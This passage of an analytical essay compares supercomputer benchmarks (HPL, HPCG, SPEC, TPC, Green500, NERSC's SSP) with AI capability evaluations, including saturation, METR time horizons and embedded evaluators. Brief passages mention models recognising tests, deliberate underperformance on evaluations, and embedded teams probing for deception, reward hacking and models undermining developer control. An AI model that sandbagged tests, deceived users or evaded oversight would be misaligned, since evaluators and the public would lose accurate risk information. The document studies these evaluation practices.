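| Frontier | 1,353 (3) | 14.05 (4) | 0.7% | 11.4 (3) |
| Aurora | 1,012 (4) | 5.61 (6) | 0.3% | 11.6 (2) |
| JUPITER Booster | 1,000 (5) | no result | – | 7.92 (5) |
| HPC7 | 572 (6) | 5.95 (5) | 0.7% | 4.3 (6) |
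| Fugaku | 442 (9) | 16.00 (3) | 3.0% | 2.0 (10) |
| CHIE-4 | 135 (21) | 3.76 (8) | 2.5% | 3.3 (7) |

Fugaku rises from ninth to third on HPCG because each of its processors has very fast memory relative to how much arithmetic it can do. It runs HPL at less than half Aurora's speed but HPCG at almost three times Aurora's. The order changes again on HPL-MxP, where LineShine drops to fourth. LineShine runs HPL-MxP only 3.6 times as fast as HPL and barely beats JUPITER Booster. It has no accelerators, as 翁 notes, so it lacks the large low-precision units that its rivals have.

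Xinhua reports that LineShine also kept first place on HPCG in November. A new Korean machine, Hangang, entered that month's list in twelfth place on HPL and eighth on HPCG.

The rankings still resemble each other more than these examples suggest. For the ten fastest machines on HPCG in June, the Spearman correlation between the HPL and HPCG rankings is 0.85. Much of that is due to size, since a machine with more processors does better on almost any test. AI benchmarks have the same problem when scores on all of them rise with general capability. Dividing HPL speed by HPCG speed removes most of the effect of size. This ratio is about 100 for LineShine and El Capitan, 28 for Fugaku and 180 for Aurora.

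*Benchmark developed by Mike Heroux gains adherents* (Sandia LabNews, 2015) reports that Heroux described HPL and HPCG as "bookends" for a machine's performance. The three large simulations on TaihuLight fit that description, running at 1.5 to 40 petaflop/s, between the machine's scores of 0.48 on HPCG and 93 on HPL. But the two scores differ by more than a hundredfold, so they give a buyer little idea of how fast a particular program will run, and Dongarra and Heroux's first requirement for HPCG was that it predict well how machines would rank on real applications.

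Memory bandwidth isn't the only limit on HPCG scores, although a common objection is that HPCG merely repeats STREAM, an older and much simpler test of bandwidth. HPCG's developers concede that the two give very similar rankings if entrants run the unmodified code on a machine with a good network. After tuning, they say, memory delays and coordination between processors also matter. El Capitan reaches 0.6% of its peak on HPCG, less than half of the 1.4% that the roofline model allows for a sparse product on its chip.

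### Whether HPCG changed anything

HPCG spread quickly at first. *New HPCG Benchmark List Goes Beyond LINPACK to Compare Supercomputers* (Webster, 2015) reports 15 entries on the first list, in mid-2014, and 25 on the second. There were over 60 by November 2015 and 80 by June 2016. The list gained only 49 entries over the next nine years, reaching 129 in November 2025 (HPCG, 2025), just over a quarter of the TOP500. Three of the ten fastest machines at the time, JUPITER Booster, Microsoft's Eagle and Italy's HPC6, had no HPCG result.

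The benchmark did reach the people who buy computers. Sandia National Laboratories' *HPCG* (2020) gives rules for running it for CTS-2, a generation of standard clusters for the US nuclear weapons laboratories. It defines a figure of merit, the number of HPCG runs that one node completes per minute, and gives 7.57 for the previous generation, CTS-1. This looks like a specification for suppliers, although the document names no contract and does not state how much the result would count. Each copy of the program runs alone on part of a single node, so the result does not measure the network or the waiting for totals that Dongarra and Heroux considered so important. The document is weak evidence that purchases were influenced by HPCG, which may have affected only the choice of memory and processors for each node.

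The share of peak performance that machines reach on HPCG has not risen on the whole, as it should have if the benchmark had changed how designers build them. Tianhe-2, the first HPCG leader in 2014, reached 1.1% of its peak. Sierra, an American machine from 2018, reaches 1.4%, and El Capitan, its successor at the same laboratory, reaches 0.6%. Among the Sandia clusters on the list, two from the CTS-1 generation reach 0.6% and 1.0%, and five from CTS-2 reach 0.4% to 0.8%. Between Tianhe-2 and LineShine, the leading HPCG score rose about 38-fold and the leading HPL score about 65-fold, so the gap between the two scores has widened.

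The highest shares, up to 5.6%, belong to Japanese-built vector machines from NEC, including the current Earth Simulator. NEC had been building computers with fast memory for decades before HPCG existed, and Fugaku's predecessor, the K computer, was already in service when Dongarra and Heroux proposed HPCG. These designs gained recognition through HPCG that they had not received through HPL. Machines designed because of HPCG are harder to find. insideHPC's *HPCG Benchmark offers a alternative way to rank Top Computers* (2018) says that HPCG better reflects the design choices behind Trinity, an American machine that was third on HPCG and seventh on HPL. Here too, HPCG benefited a machine that its designers had already planned.

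The share of peak can also rise because the peak is lower. CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia's B200 chip, reaches 2.5%, while machines with the earlier H100 mostly reach 0.5% to 1%. The B200 has faster memory than the H100, but also a lower peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit peak of its successor, the B300, is far lower still. With 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the B300 could run a sparse product at up to 8/6 = 1.3 teraflop/s, which is about its entire 64-bit peak. A buyer who judged machines by this percentage alone would prefer the B300 because it lacks nearly all of the B200's 64-bit arithmetic units. HPCG speed is a better guide than the ratio.

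### Why HPL still sets the rank

*Alternatives Emerge as Linpack Loses Ground* (HPCwire, 2013) reported that HPCG's developers wanted only an alternative ranking beside HPL. An owner who has run HPL therefore already has a place on the list and gains little from a second test. Machine time is a weak reason to skip HPCG, because a valid run can take half an hour, compared with four and a half hours for LineShine's HPL run. The time engineers spend on tuning is a bigger obstacle. Owners also have less reason to publicize a result when their machine reaches only 0.6% of its peak.

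HPCG has too few entries to set the rank. It covers only 26% of the machines on today's list, less than the 40% that was too little for the NAS Parallel Benchmarks in 1993, so almost three quarters of the machines would have no position. The editors could require an HPCG result with every new entry, but the list had only 27 new systems in November 2026, and they may not want to discourage submissions.

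In June 2026 the list's authors passed responsibility for it to the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. ISC High Performance's *Connecting the Dots* (2026) lists Dongarra, Strohmaier and Satoshi Matsuoka, whose institute runs Fugaku, among the members of the new steering committee. The November list still used HPL.

### AI benchmarks that run out of questions

HPL cannot saturate, because flop/s has no maximum and the program generates a larger random matrix when a machine has more memory. Most AI benchmarks consist of a fixed set of questions, so no model can score above 100%, and their developers write a harder set when the old one saturates. The table gives approximate best scores for several successive tests.

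| Field | Benchmark | Introduced | Best score at the start | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 92% (late 2024) |
| Knowledge | GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | 94% (February 2026) |
| Knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 9% | 57% (April 2026) |
| Coding | HumanEval | July 2021 | 29% | 92% (June 2024) |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 81% (early 2026) |
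| Coding | SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 23% | 80% (2026) |
| Hacking | Cybench | August 2024 | 17.5% | about 100% (February 2026) |
| Hacking | CyberGym | June 2025 | 12% | 83% (April 2026) |

MMLU asks multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects, and GPQA asks science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. HumanEval has 164 short programming exercises. OpenAI no longer recommends either of the SWE-bench tests. Cybench has 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. Its 17.5% score was for single attempts, while its 100% score is for Claude Opus 4.6 with up to 30 tries per challenge, so part of the rise comes from allowing more attempts. CyberGym asks models to reproduce known weaknesses in open-source programs. Newer models are stronger than those in the table.

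MMLU stayed useful for about four years and SWE-bench Pro for less than one. Once a benchmark is saturated, the differences between models become too small to measure. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model that scores 95% has answered only four more correctly than one that scores 93%. The standard formula for comparing two success rates gives that two-point gap a standard error of 2.4 points. Flaws in the questions also begin to affect scores more than the models' mistakes do. One review estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, close to the share that the best models still got wrong.

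Writing harder questions can make wrong official answers more common. For Humanity's Last Exam, about a thousand specialists wrote questions, and the organizers kept only those that leading models failed. This filter guaranteed low initial scores, but it also favoured questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answered one of these correctly was marked as failing. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined. As questions get harder, fewer reviewers are qualified to catch these mistakes.

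Replacing a test also breaks the record of progress. A score of 57% on Humanity's Last Exam cannot be compared with 92% on MMLU. The TOP500 avoided this by keeping HPL and adding HPCG beside it. AI researchers can do something similar by running both tests on the same models for a while. Epoch AI uses such overlaps in its Capabilities Index. It assumes that

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

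where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates models. If some models have taken both an easy and a hard test, a computer can estimate all these numbers together and place every model on one scale. The scale has no maximum, but it still needs new benchmarks at the top. It also assumes that a single number describes ability, and a dangerous model may be unusually good at just one thing.

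### METR's time horizon

METR introduced a measure in March 2025 that uses time instead of a percentage. Its staff collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and found out how long skilled people needed for them, which ranged from seconds to many hours. They then tested models on the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

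where t is the time a person needs and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is 50%, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. It is the length of the tasks by human working time, and the model itself may finish them much faster or slower.

In METR's first results, the tasks that a model completed 80% of the time were about five times shorter than those it completed half the time (k = 0.86). A model with a one-hour time horizon would therefore succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon does not mean that people can leave the model unsupervised for an hour. For work that needs a 99% success rate, the same curve gives a task length of about 17 seconds.

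The best model in the first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer data showed a doubling time closer to four months. Unlike a percentage, this measure can keep doubling. Outsiders can also understand hours of work more easily than a score on a set of puzzles.

But METR still needs tasks long enough for the models to fail. It enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, including 31 that take people more than eight hours. A month later it estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that its tasks were nearly saturated. In March 2026 it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, about as far as it could measure without new tasks. Because the models fail so few tasks, there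 is little data on where success drops to 50%, and the upper part of the curve is largely extrapolation.

METR's scale has no upper limit, but measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks, which get more expensive with every doubling. Suppose METR pays three people $100 an hour to attempt each new task. Timing a 16-hour task costs $4,800, and timing one that takes a month of work, about 170 hours, costs $51,000. Fifty month-long tasks would cost over $2.5 million before anyone tested a model. If horizons double every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to 170 in about 14 months, and timing the new tasks would take over a month of that. HPL's larger problems take some machine time, but nobody has to invent them or time a person solving them.

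### What a harder test cannot restore

HPCG's designers chose operations that laboratories' programs already used, and accepted that every machine would score poorly. AI benchmark designers more often look for questions that current models get wrong. Such questions make models' scores differ again, which is enough for a customer choosing a model or a researcher tracking progress, but they are no more relevant to whether a model could cause harm. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, includes questions about a small bone in hummingbirds and an ancient inscription, and learning to answer them doesn't make a model more dangerous.

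METR's horizon is closer to practical work, since an agent that can carry out long projects could also carry out a long attack. But METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic graders, and nobody is trying to stop the model. A horizon of 16 hours in software implies little about laboratory biology, where the model cannot do the work itself. Even for hacking, someone has to find out how many hours of expert work a particular attack requires and which parts resemble METR's tasks.

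While models failed most of Cybench's challenges, a developer could argue that they were unlikely to manage a serious attack, provided that the tester had tried hard to make them succeed. Once a model saturates the benchmark by solving all 40, the developer can no longer make that argument, although the result does not prove that the model could break into a defended company. Failure on a harder replacement is reassuring only if the new test is no harder than the attack. Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with the old test at 3, a real attack at 6 and the new test at 9. A model with an ability of 7 passes the old test and fails the new one, yet it can carry out the attack. The new test would correctly rank this model below one with an ability of 9, but it would be wrong to conclude from the failure that the model is safe. To know whether a test is too hard to be reassuring, its designers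 have to study the attack as well as the models.

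## Rules, audits and retirement dates

A better benchmark can still mislead if the people who run it are free to choose the settings, hide the details or publish only their best result. SPEC has replaced its processor suites six times since 1989, but much of its work goes into rules for testers. The rules are meant to let others reproduce a published result and compare it fairly with those for other machines.

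### From a test run to a published SPEC result

SPEC sells its current suites, CPU 2026, as source code for $3,000. The tester, usually the company that makes the server, picks a compiler and its settings. SPEC's tools then run every program three times and use the median time, or run it twice and use the slower time. This prevents testers from making dozens of runs and publishing the best one, a trick included in Bailey's 2004 talk.

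Testers can report two kinds of score. For the "base" score, they must use the same compiler and settings for all programs written in the same language. For the "peak" score, they may choose different settings for each program. SPEC intends the base score for users who care about speed but don't want to spend time tuning each program. The peak score is optional, but SPEC's website doesn't publish one without a base score.

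Base became mandatory with the 1995 suites. SPEC's *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks* also limited base to four compiler options, not counting any that a program needed to compile. SPEC admitted that the number was arbitrary, but it wanted to discourage long lists of options, like the 18 that one manufacturer had used for a single program two years earlier. The limit was easy to get around because a compiler's maker can put many optimizations behind one option.

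The 2026 rules ban some types of optimization in base. Testers may not run a program to learn how it behaves and then use what they learned to recompile it. They also may not tell the compiler to assume anything about a program that the compiler could not work out from the code, because the same assumption could make a customer's program crash. In both base and peak, no setting may contain the name of a file, variable or routine from the benchmark. DEC's LINPACK setting that named daxpy would break this rule.

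A published result must contain everything another tester needs to repeat it, including the configuration file and an explanation of every setting. The tester must also describe how the memory modules are arranged if a buyer could arrange them in several ways and the choice affects speed. All the parts must be on sale within three months. If the tester used a pre-production machine and learns that the final product will be more than 1.75% slower, the tester must publish a new result.

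SPEC reviews results for two weeks before publishing them on its website. The committee's chair assigns each result to a primary reviewer, who should not work for a company that supplied performance-relevant technology for the tested machine. The other members can read it too. According to SPEC (2026), the processor committee includes AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel, Nvidia and six other companies, so the reviewers are mostly competitors. They might ask whether the manufacturer really supports a certain setting, and SPEC can hold the result until they have an answer. Reviewers could also learn about a rival's new optimizations this way, so SPEC tells members not to use any from a submission until its review is over.

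If the committee votes that a result breaks the rules, the submitter can appeal to SPEC's steering committee and then to its board. Under the default voting rule, a motion needs more than two thirds of the votes, which is eight if all eleven companies vote. A submitter with three allies could therefore block a finding against itself. A committee can switch to a simple majority.

SPEC can also act after publication by replacing the scores on a non-compliant result with "NC" and explaining why at the top of the page. This penalty is harsher than the note it attached to results from Intel's compiler. The page stays online, so a company that broke the rules can't remove the record by withdrawing the result.

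Companies may publish scores elsewhere without a review, but then any SPEC member can demand the raw files, and the tester has ten working days to supply them. This gives competitors a reason to check each other's scores. In SPEC's example, company A claims a score of 1,000, and its rival, company B, requests the files and discovers that A needed 50 chips. B may then advertise that its own machine scores 999 with 25 chips.

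SPEC has no independent auditors, and its rules explicitly rely on the tester's honesty. Trusting testers is less risky because a competitor with the same machine and a licence can repeat a result in a few days. On one 2019 server, running all four suites with base and peak settings took about 100 hours in total.

### How SPEC closes an old suite

SPEC released CPU 2026 on 5 May 2026. Its 52 benchmarks come from 38 applications, chosen from more than 70 candidates, and include a Python interpreter, a chess engine and a model of ocean currents. The suites contain more than twice as much source code as their predecessors.

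The release also started the timetable SPEC had announced for retiring the 2017 suites. After three months, in early August, anyone submitting a CPU 2017 result to SPEC's website also had to submit a CPU 2026 result. After six months, in early November, SPEC was to stop accepting CPU 2017 results. Companies can still publish new CPU 2017 results elsewhere if they say plainly that the suite has been retired.

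A company that did well on an old test has a reason to keep using it, and SPEC's retirement timetable limits how long it can. The three months of paired results also help readers compare the two suites. SPEC offers no formula for converting scores between them, because a machine can do relatively better on one set of programs than on the other.

But SPEC starts the countdown only when a successor is ready. CPU 2006 lasted eleven years and CPU 2017 nine, which gave compiler writers a long time to study them. AI benchmarks need to be replaced much sooner, since SWE-bench Pro went from new to nearly saturated in less than a year. Church and Alonso want AI researchers to retire a task once it is too easy or once higher scores no longer lead to better results in real work. They point out that most AI benchmarks have no organization responsible for retiring tasks. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench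 Verified, it could only advise other developers to do the same, whereas SPEC can refuse results from a benchmark it has retired.

### Database tests and compulsory auditors

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry group, publishes tests of database systems. An early test, TPC-A, imitated a bank that processes many small deposits and withdrawals. In 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of inflating its TPC-A results with an option called discrete transactions. This option sped up short, simple transactions, like those in TPC-A, by skipping some of the records a database normally keeps so that it can undo a change.

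Tech Monitor reports that the council responded by adding Clause 0 to its rules. The clause banned benchmark specials and required that customers in the market the test represents use the tested product or be able to buy it. The council also made independent audits compulsory, where before it had only recommended them. It licenses the auditors, and the manufacturers pay them. Kim Shanley, the council's chief executive, told members that lax enforcement of the spirit of the rules had damaged the council's credibility.

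TPC's *Disclosure Requirements* describes this process for TPC-D, a later test. A certified auditor had to review the result, and the company had to file a full report before announcing it. For the next 60 days, any member company could challenge the result. A technical board handled the challenges, and the membership confirmed its decisions. An auditor who depends on the manufacturer for fees has some reason to be lenient, but competitors could read the report, so an auditor who missed something obvious risked embarrassment. The TPC still requires an audit before submission, and its *Who We Are* names the certified auditors.

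Auditors can enforce a benchmark's rules, but they can't fix a benchmark that legitimate product improvements have made meaningless. This happened to TPC-D, which used a fixed set of questions about a large sales database. In the late 1990s database makers added a feature that worked out the answers to expected questions in advance and stored them, so some of the questions took almost no time. Businesses that ran the same reports every week wanted this feature, so it was not a benchmark special. But the score no longer measured how fast a database could answer a new question. In 1999 the TPC replaced TPC-D with two tests, only one of which allowed stored answers. Useful compilers had made Matrix300 meaningless in a similar way.

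### The Green500's power loophole

The Green500 ranks supercomputers by HPL speed per watt:

efficiency = speed over the whole run / average power during the measurement

Until 2016, owners following the least demanding of three sets of rules could measure power during only a fifth of the run's main phase, as long as they left out its first and last tenths. They could also measure just 1/64 of the machine and scale up the result.

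This was reasonable when the rules were written, because machines drew almost constant power during an HPL run. Graphics processors changed that. The table of numbers that HPL works on shrinks with every step of the elimination, and towards the end it is too small to keep the processors busy, so they draw less power. Scogland, Azose and colleagues, in *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements*, give the average power of four machines in kilowatts:

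| Machine | Whole main phase | First fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosse (no GPUs) | 398.7 | 398.1 | 398.2 |
| Sequoia (no GPUs) | 11,503 | 11,629 | 11,244 |
| Piz Daint (with GPUs) | 833.4 | 873.8 | 698.4 |
| L-CSC (with GPUs) | 59.1 | 63.9 | 46.8 |

The rules did not let owners measure power over the whole last fifth of the run, but they could still measure late in the run and get a low figure. In November 2013 the Japanese cluster TSUBAME-KFC reduced its measured power by 10.9% by choosing the best interval. Efficiency is performance divided by power, so this raised its measured efficiency by 12%. A year later the German cluster L-CSC took first place, leading the third-placed machine by less than 20%. Choosing the best interval could have raised its measured efficiency by 23.9%, so the loophole was large enough to change the top of the list.

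*Re-Visiting Power Measurement for the Green500* (Scogland, 2014) proposed measuring power over the entire main phase of the run. *Trends in Energy-Efficient Supercomputing* (Feng, 2020) dates the adoption of the new method to January 2016, just over two years after TSUBAME-KFC's result. Owners must now also measure at least a tenth of the machine and include the network. TOP500 publishes the method with a checklist, and an owner who follows it can no longer choose a favourable part of the run to measure.

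The change had less effect on owners who didn't want to measure. In November 2014 the list had 267 power figures, 34 of them measured and the rest calculated. By June 2020, according to Feng, owners had submitted 185 figures and only 21 were calculated, but 316 machines had no figure. Of the machines submitted in 2020, 12 had a figure and 41 didn't. The figures were better, but most owners still gave none. Stricter rules for AI evaluations could have the same result if developers remain free not to publish.

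### Can competitors police each other?

SPEC's members sell the products they rate. A journalist once asked whether this meant letting foxes guard the henhouse, and Mashey replied that "nobody is better than a fox" at keeping other foxes away from the hens. In the talk that Church and Alonso retell, he said that fierce competitors can cooperate well once they trust each other and see that cooperating saves them work.

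SPEC's founding supports this. In the 1980s, engineers at several companies faced marketing staff who wanted an extra instruction just to raise the Dhrystone score. The owner of a Silicon Valley bar, who knew a lot about computers, challenged the engineers to come up with something better. When they compared notes, they found that they were testing with many of the same programs, such as the GCC compiler, but with different inputs. A common test would spare them the duplicate work and give them a better answer for the marketing staff.

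Mashey's argument depends on two conditions. First, a company must lose when a competitor gets away with an inflated score. This is true of processors, because a customer who believes the score may buy the wrong one. Second, competitors must be able to discover the inflation. They can usually do this by repeating a result, but they can't always see why a machine did well. More than 2,600 results with Intel's special optimization appeared before SPEC ruled against it.

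The first condition mostly fails for tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose developer A believes that developer B's model got a low score because B gave it poor tools. If A proves this, B may have to delay its release, which is worth G to A. But evaluators may then use the better tools on A's models too. Let q be the probability of that, and L the cost to A if it happens. A gains from speaking up only if

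G > qL

L is close to zero for an honest processor maker, because a ban on cheating costs it nothing, but L can be large for an honest AI developer, because better tools will raise its own models' scores as well. If G is $50 million, L is $200 million and q is one half, A does better by keeping quiet.

A developer that has already rated its own model as dangerous and paid for the safeguards is an important exception, because it has little more to lose from a tougher test. It also competes with companies that have avoided those costs, so it has good reason to ask why a competitor's equally capable model got a lower rating. Mashey's reply could therefore hold for developers above a capability threshold, but developers below it would share an interest in weak tests.

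The second condition is also harder to meet. Anyone can buy a server, but competitors need the developer's cooperation to test an internal model, or a version of a public model without its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings. They looked mainly at behaviour, such as deception and willingness to help with harmful requests. Each had also agreed to the exchange in advance, whereas a SPEC member is entitled to see a competitor's raw files.

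### MLPerf and private test sets

The AI industry already has something much like SPEC in MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for AI hardware run by the consortium MLCommons. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a required quality. Testers repeat the run several times, discard the fastest and slowest, and average the rest. In the "closed" division, everyone must use an equivalent model and training method, so the results compare the hardware and its software. The "open" division allows other methods. The two divisions resemble SPEC's base and peak, though the open division permits much bigger changes than peak does.

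MLPerf's entrants must share their code, and they review one another's results before publication. The rules forbid software that detects the benchmark. In tests of how fast a system answers queries, one check is to send the same query repeatedly. If the system becomes much faster, it is probably storing its answers. MLCommons also changes the tasks between rounds. In 2025, it replaced a training task based on GPT-3 with one based on the newer Llama 3.1.

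These rules suit MLPerf because its entrants sell hardware and want high scores. MLPerf fixes the quality of the model and measures only time, not what the model can do, so its results can't show whether a model is dangerous.

Benchmarks for the models themselves more often rely on secrecy. Developers can't train on private questions by accident, and would find it harder to do so on purpose. SPEC instead gives every licensee the source code of its programs. This makes benchmark specials possible, but it also lets outsiders find errors. OpenAI's engineers found the unfair pylint test in SWE-bench Verified only because they could read it. Readers of a score from a private test have to trust that someone has checked the questions.

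A company may have access to the private questions used to test its models. OpenAI paid for most of the problems in FrontierMath and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only when OpenAI announced o3's score, and later withheld the solutions to some problems for independent checks. A tester who runs a private test on a company's servers also sends the questions to that company, and has to rely on its promise not to keep them or train on them. Each use therefore adds to the risk of exposure, so the test's owner needs a plan for replacing questions even if models still do poorly on them.

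### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can examine a model without competing with its developer. At first they mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions since GPT-4, and their tests of GPT-5 covered hacking, laboratory planning, long independent tasks and deception. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing shortly before release is not enough, because a model can do serious harm inside the company before then, the risk depends on the company's monitoring as well as the model, and the model may recognise the test. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees throughout development.

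Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR, an outside organization, had already reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that rests on non-public evidence. METR (2026) kept its original review online beside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic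 to change the public report as well. Readers can see that something changed and why, as they can with SPEC's corrected pages.

Readers can repeat a SPEC result, but readers of METR's review have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. A reviewer can partly remedy this by saying how much the missing evidence matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. But even a narrow right to redact can remove what readers most need. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of AI research. Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may well be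 true, but the redaction leaves outsiders unable to check the assessment.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

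Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four evaluators can publish their findings independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The terms also cover disputes and conflicts of interest, as SPEC's do. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which matters because a report that finds no problem means little unless readers know what the evaluators were allowed to examine.

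OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of organizations and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. The teams' short stays are also a weakness, because a team that leaves after six weeks won't see the next model.

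The pilots also cover different things from the tests that determine capability thresholds. OpenAI says its assessors will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Those assessors may learn a lot about whether a model deceives its users without finding out whether a low score on a biology test came from poor elicitation. Someone would have to repeat the biology test with better tools to catch that error.

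Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to try to confirm or refute. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. METR and Apollo can publish a disagreement, but they cannot withdraw a developer's claim or stop a release, whereas SPEC can refuse to publish a score or strike it out.

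### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make the models misbehave. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to draw out a model's abilities as well as realistic attackers could, and to guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. They report the results to the EU's AI Office.

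The code deals directly with scores that are too low, which SPEC never had to do. But it doesn't set a common computing budget or set of tools, so two developers can comply and still produce scores that nobody can compare. Much of the evidence also goes to a regulator instead of the public. A regulator can demand more detail than a company would publish, but competitors and independent researchers can't check that evidence for mistakes.

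California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The TPC made a similar change when it went from recommending audits to requiring them. How much the Illinois audits add will depend on whether auditors repeat tests or only confirm that a company followed its own procedures. An auditor who only checks procedures could approve a badly designed biology test because the company ran it as planned. A company may also release several new models between annual audits, whereas a TPC auditor sees each result before publication.

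The table compares the voluntary arrangements with SPEC's.

| | Common settings | Enough public detail to repeat the test | Who checks | How tests are retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC | Yes, for base | Yes | Competitors | Dates set when a successor appears |
| MLPerf | Yes, in the closed division | Yes | Competitors | Tasks change between rounds |
| Private test sets | Sometimes | No | Usually the test's owner | Up to the owner |
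| METR at Anthropic | No | No | Resident outsiders | No rule |
| OpenAI's assessors | No | No | Outsiders, for limited periods | No rule |

Base and peak scores would be useful in tests of dangerous abilities, but peak would have to be the mandatory one. SPEC requires base, because most customers won't tune every program, and leaves peak optional. An AI developer could likewise report a base score, measured with standard tools and a standard budget, so that readers can compare models. But the safety decision depends on what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so it should be based on a peak score measured with the strongest possible elicitation. SPEC doesn't need to make manufacturers work hard on peak, because a high score helps them sell. An AI developer would need a rule about the minimum effort, and someone outside the company would have to check that the effort was real.

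## Tests built from the user's own work or from the feared harm

Even with better benchmarks and stricter rules, a buyer gets scores for programs that somebody else chose. A computing centre can instead require suppliers to run the programs its own scientists use. *The NERSC Sustained System Performance (SSP) Metric* (Kramer, Shalf and Strohmaier, 2005) says the overriding question in a purchase is "What performance will this system deliver to our workload?" NERSC, the Energy Department's centre in Berkeley, has based its purchases on that question since the late 1990s.

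### Choosing programs from the real workload

In 2007 NERSC had 291 regular research projects and about a hundred special or start-up ones, so its staff had to pick a few programs to represent hundreds. They started with tools that recorded what each program did without slowing it down much. The records didn't show what a program was for, and the most common program name was "a.out", the compiler's default, so the staff also talked to the scientists. They ranked programs by computing time and by importance to their field. They also added some new methods that few people used yet, because the machine might still be running four to six years after the request for bids.

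NERSC chose seven programs for the purchase known as NERSC-5, from climate, chemistry, fusion, astrophysics, particle physics, materials science and biology. Each came with fixed input data and a fixed number of processors, such as 64 or 256. The input has to be fixed because the same program can take a completely different path through its code on a different problem.

NERSC uses whole programs as benchmarks because cutting a kernel out of a complex program takes a lot of work, and the kernel no longer shows how the parts of the machine affect each other. NERSC still runs kernels to find out why a machine is slow.

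### The Sustained System Performance formula

Kramer, in *Performance*, a chapter of a draft dissertation, sets out the calculation. For each test program, let f be the number of arithmetic operations, counted once on a reference machine, m the number of processors it runs on, and t the running time in seconds. The speed per processor is

p = f / (m × t)

For a machine with N processors and k test programs, the Sustained System Performance is then

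SSP = N × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

Here is a small example with invented figures for a machine with 10,000 processors:

| Program | Operations (trillions) | Processors | Time (seconds) | Gigaflop/s per processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 120 | 240 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Fusion | 128 | 256 | 500 | 1.0 |
| Materials | 512 | 256 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

The geometric mean of the three speeds is 1 gigaflop/s, so the machine's SSP is 10 teraflop/s. Since f is the same for every machine, only the running time matters, and a supplier gains nothing by doing extra arithmetic.

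With a geometric mean, doubling the speed of any one program raises this score by 26%. With an arithmetic mean, doubling the materials program would raise it by 57% and doubling the climate program by only 14%, so suppliers would concentrate on the program that already ran fastest. NERSC had used arithmetic and harmonic means in earlier versions, but Kramer and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted performance better.

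Multiplying by N assumes the machine can run many jobs side by side without slowing down. NERSC checks this with a separate test that imitates a day's workload at the centre, including jobs that need the whole machine, and compares the elapsed time with the theoretical minimum.

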